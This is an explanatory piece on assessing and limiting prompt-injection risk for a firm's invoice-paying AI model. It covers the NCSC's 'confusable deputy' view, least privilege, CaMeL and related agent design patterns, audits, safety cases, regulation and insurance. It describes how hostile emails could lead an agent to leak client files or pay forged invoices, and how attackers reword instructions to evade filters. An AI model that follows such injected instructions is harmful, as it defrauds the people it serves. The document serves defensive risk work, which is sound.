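The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its position in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, one of its technical directors. He warns that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. The fix for SQL injection isn't available here, because a language model only predicts the next token.

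David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its special permissions on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C doubts they can fix a language model the same way. He therefore advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

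He still sees some use in marking outside text as data, which makes injection harder. He is warier of filters that block known phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He is also warier of any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection. The most important protection is ordinary software that restricts what the model can do. This is consistent with the adaptive tests, in which most of the defences that failed relied on the model or a filter to recognise the attack.

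### Limiting what the assistant can do

The oldest principle of this kind is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. David C repeats a strict version from an online discussion between Simon Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. Under it, a model that reads something from an outsider should drop to the outsider's permissions. A stranger can send the firm an invoice but can't approve the payment, so an assistant that has read the invoice can only queue it, and something else has to release the money.

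An agent's permissions affect its risk more than the model's intelligence does. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security firm Forcepoint calls a browser assistant that can only summarise pages "low-risk". Cline's agent needed to read and label reports, but it could also run commands. Cline has since made changes that don't depend on a model noticing an attack. It removed the agent and replaced its long-lived publishing credential for the affected package with credentials tied to individual releases. It also says that any future automation will have read-only access and no way to run commands.

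Two rules of thumb help designers find dangerous combinations. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of these properties unless a person approves its actions. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a talk by Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who finds both rules useful but warns that some attacks need only two of the properties. For example, if a firm denied its assistant access to client files, fraudsters could no longer steal them through it, but they could still send it forged invoices to obtain a false payment.

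Human approval works best for actions that the firm can't reverse. If the firm pays 10,000 invoices a year and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes 500 hours. If staff check only payments to new suppliers or new bank accounts, and these make up 5% of the total, the same checks take 25 hours, which leaves room to spend longer on each one. The firm would then need other controls for false invoices that use a known supplier's existing account.

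A limit on the total can cap the loss, as in the firm's $400,000 plan, and a limit on the rate gives staff time to notice an attack. If the software also stops unapproved payments at $10,000 a day, fraudsters need at least 40 days to use up the annual limit. Lists of permitted actions are less reliable. Poireault reports Fogel's warning that such lists made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

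### CaMeL

The best-known design that combines these ideas is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out instructions step by step. Suppose a manager at the firm asks the assistant to pay today's invoices from approved suppliers.

The first model, called the privileged model, receives only the manager's request. It writes a short program that fetches today's emails, gets the supplier's name and the amount from each, looks up the supplier's bank account in the firm's records, and makes the payment. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the emails and extracts the names and amounts for the program. It has no tools, so it can't pay anyone or send anything.

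The interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may see it. Before each action, it checks those labels against rules the firm wrote. A rule might require account numbers to come from the firm's records, never from an email. If an email contains an instruction to send out the client list, nothing happens, because the program has no step that sends the list and the email can't add one.

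The guarantee depends on the interpreter and the rules, so it holds even if the attacker completely controls what the quarantined model writes. But it covers only the flow of data and the choice of actions. If a forged invoice names a real supplier and a false amount, the quarantined model will pass on that amount and the program will pay it unless a rule checks it against an order. CaMeL also can't guarantee that a summary of an email is true. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if the rules are too strict, staff will get so many approval requests that they may stop reading them.

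On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. If the firm's saving fell in proportion to the tasks completed, it would drop from $500,000 to about $458,000. Preventing nine false payments a year would make up for that loss, not counting the cost of the extra tokens.

The loss in usefulness can be far larger. *Beyond Instruction Override* reports a 13.3% completion rate, at which the firm would save less than $70,000 a year. The design suits jobs whose steps a program can set out in advance, such as paying invoices, but it handles requests like "do whatever this email asks" badly because the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email. The firm should therefore measure the loss on its own invoices before relying on either figure.

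### Six patterns for safer agents

Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, described six simpler patterns in a 2025 paper on securing agents. All six follow one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. The table applies the patterns to the firm.

| Pattern | How the firm could use it | What an attacker could still do |
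|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a manager's request into one item from a fixed menu and never reads the emails | Nothing by email, but the assistant can't read invoices |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it opens any email | Change the details of a planned step, such as the amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each invoice and returns only a supplier number and an amount | Falsify the result for that invoice, but not for others |
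| Dual model | One model reads emails without tools, and another uses tools without reading emails | Falsify the values that pass between them |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The model turns a supplier's question into a database query and deletes the question before writing the reply | Choose a misleading query, but not dictate the reply |

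The patterns differ in how much they reduce flexibility, which the paper discusses using ten example applications but doesn't measure. The firm could combine several patterns. For example, a separate copy of the model could read each invoice, ordinary software could compare the result with the firm's orders, and a person could approve any new bank account.

In most of the patterns, the attacker can still falsify data, so the assistant remains exposed to fraud. But a good design can reduce prompt injection to ordinary invoice fraud, for which the firm already has records and long-established controls, such as matching invoices to orders and deliveries.

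### Updating the estimate

Once the assistant is in use, the firm can replace some of its assumptions with evidence. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian models can take in results from red teams and incidents as they arrive. Suppose the firm begins by thinking that success rates of 0.1% and 3% are equally likely. In the first month it receives 167 hostile emails and discovers no false payments. The probability that the rate is 3% falls from 50% to

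0.97¹⁶⁷ / (0.97¹⁶⁷ + 0.999¹⁶⁷) = 0.7%

This assumes that the firm would already have discovered any false payments. If it discovers only half of them within the month, the probability falls only to about 8%, and if it discovers none that soon, the quiet month provides no evidence. The firm therefore needs to know how long it usually takes to discover a fraud.

Random audits help with this. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of a model's decisions, whether or not anyone suspects an attack. At a 3% success rate, 60 of the firm's 10,000 payments a year, or 0.6%, would be false. If staff called the suppliers behind 500 randomly chosen payments and found them all genuine, the firm could rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. Unlike a red team's results, the audit measures what real attackers achieved, but it can't predict what they will do next.

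Monitoring can reveal an attack before it succeeds. Attackers usually need several tries, so David C advises organisations to log the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools, and to investigate failed attempts to use a tool. If failures rise suddenly, the firm should raise its estimate of how many people are attacking it and how hard they are trying. Logs that show few failures are less informative, because a fraudster with a private copy of the assistant can make all their mistakes on that copy.

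Apruzzese and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and Google runs one for its AI products. A valid report proves that an attack route exists, so the route should go into the fault tree, but the report doesn't show how often criminals use it. If nobody claims a $10,000 reward, finding a flaw may take more than $10,000 worth of effort, but that inference holds only if skilled people have tried. A bounty is also useless if nobody reads the reports. Cline had 39 days to act on Khan's private warning before he made it public.

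When another company has an incident, the firm should ask whether the same sequence of events could happen in its own systems. After the Cline incident, for example, it might check whether a harmless-looking agent shares storage or credentials with one that can make payments.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not a problem that you "solve" and move on from. The firm should reassess the risk whenever it changes the model or adds a tool, data source or permission. Cline's trouble began with a new permission rather than a new model. The firm should also reassess the risk when someone publishes an attack through a channel it uses, such as calendar invitations.

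The firm can also set a numerical trigger. If it expects five false payments a month, chance alone would produce 11 or more in about 1.4% of months. Eleven or more would be a good reason to suspend automatic payments and find out what has changed.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Offshore oil companies and railways have long had to write them. In 2025 Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an example for safeguards against misuse of a language model. It uses red teaming to estimate the effort needed to get past the safeguards, then estimates how much harm would remain if real attackers needed the same effort.

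The main claim in a short case for the firm might be that hostile emails can't cost it more than $400,000 a year through payments that no person has approved. The table divides this claim into three smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software stops unapproved payments at $400,000 | It blocked every test payment over the limit, in each currency the firm uses | All payments go through this software | A refund or card payment that the software doesn't count |
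| The assistant can't change the limit or the payment records | A tester with the assistant's permissions tried to change them and failed | The permissions are still the same | An update that lets the assistant edit the records |
| Payments count as approved only if a person has seen the original invoice | The approval screen shows the original, and logs confirm that staff opened it | The assistant can't alter the original | An invoice that the assistant can replace before staff see it |

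Listing these findings in the last column makes the argument easier to challenge, and the firm can monitor several of them automatically. The case doesn't rely on a success rate. It doesn't cover leaks of confidential files, which would need a separate argument.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because someone who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. One of her examples was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Leveson wanted analysts to try to show that a system is unsafe instead.

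Her criticism applies to the firm's case too. The manager who wants to keep the assistant would probably test the payments the software was written to handle. The firm could give the last column to somebody who gains nothing if the case succeeds, and record what that person tried as well as what they found. This would reduce the bias, but it wouldn't help the firm find a route nobody thinks to look for.

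### What the law requires

Recent laws require some developers to assess risks but give little detail on how. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for providers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods for modelling systemic risks but doesn't define them, and that experts haven't agreed on what they are. A developer could therefore submit a Bayesian network, a set of scenarios or a few worst cases as state of the art.

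The AI Act also has rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring. Developers of these systems must take appropriate measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, but the Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate. An assistant that only pays invoices would probably not be classed as high-risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If every hostile email fooled the firm's assistant for a year, the harm would still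 be far below that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue over $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

These duties apply to the companies that build the most powerful models, not to a firm that only buys an assistant. The published frameworks may tell the firm something about its supplier, but they deal mainly with catastrophes. The firm would do better to ask in its contract for figures on prompt injection, notice of any change of model, and timely reports of incidents.

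### Insurance

Some insurers exclude harm involving AI and others cover parts of it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as libel, so they would rarely pay for a false invoice even without the exclusions. Cyber and crime insurance is more relevant. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that explicitly covers security failures caused by AI and payments that criminals obtain with deepfakes.

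The firm still has to read the definitions. Cover for payment fraud often applies when a criminal tricks an employee into sending money, and an insurer might argue that the assistant isn't an employee. The firm should get a written answer on this point before it relies on the policy.

Munich Re has sold insurance against poorly performing AI since 2018. An insurer can price that risk by testing a model on typical data, as long as the data the model later receives are similar. Insurers can't price prompt injection with the same confidence, because attackers change their methods and there are few past claims to learn from. A premium for the firm's assistant would therefore reflect the insurer's judgement more than a measured attack success rate.

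Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. In November 2025 Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at the same time. Payment limits would also help with this. If one new attack fooled the same assistant 90% of the time at 1,000 firms like this one, they could lose $9 billion in a year. A working limit of $400,000 at each firm would cap their combined losses from unapproved payments at $400 million.
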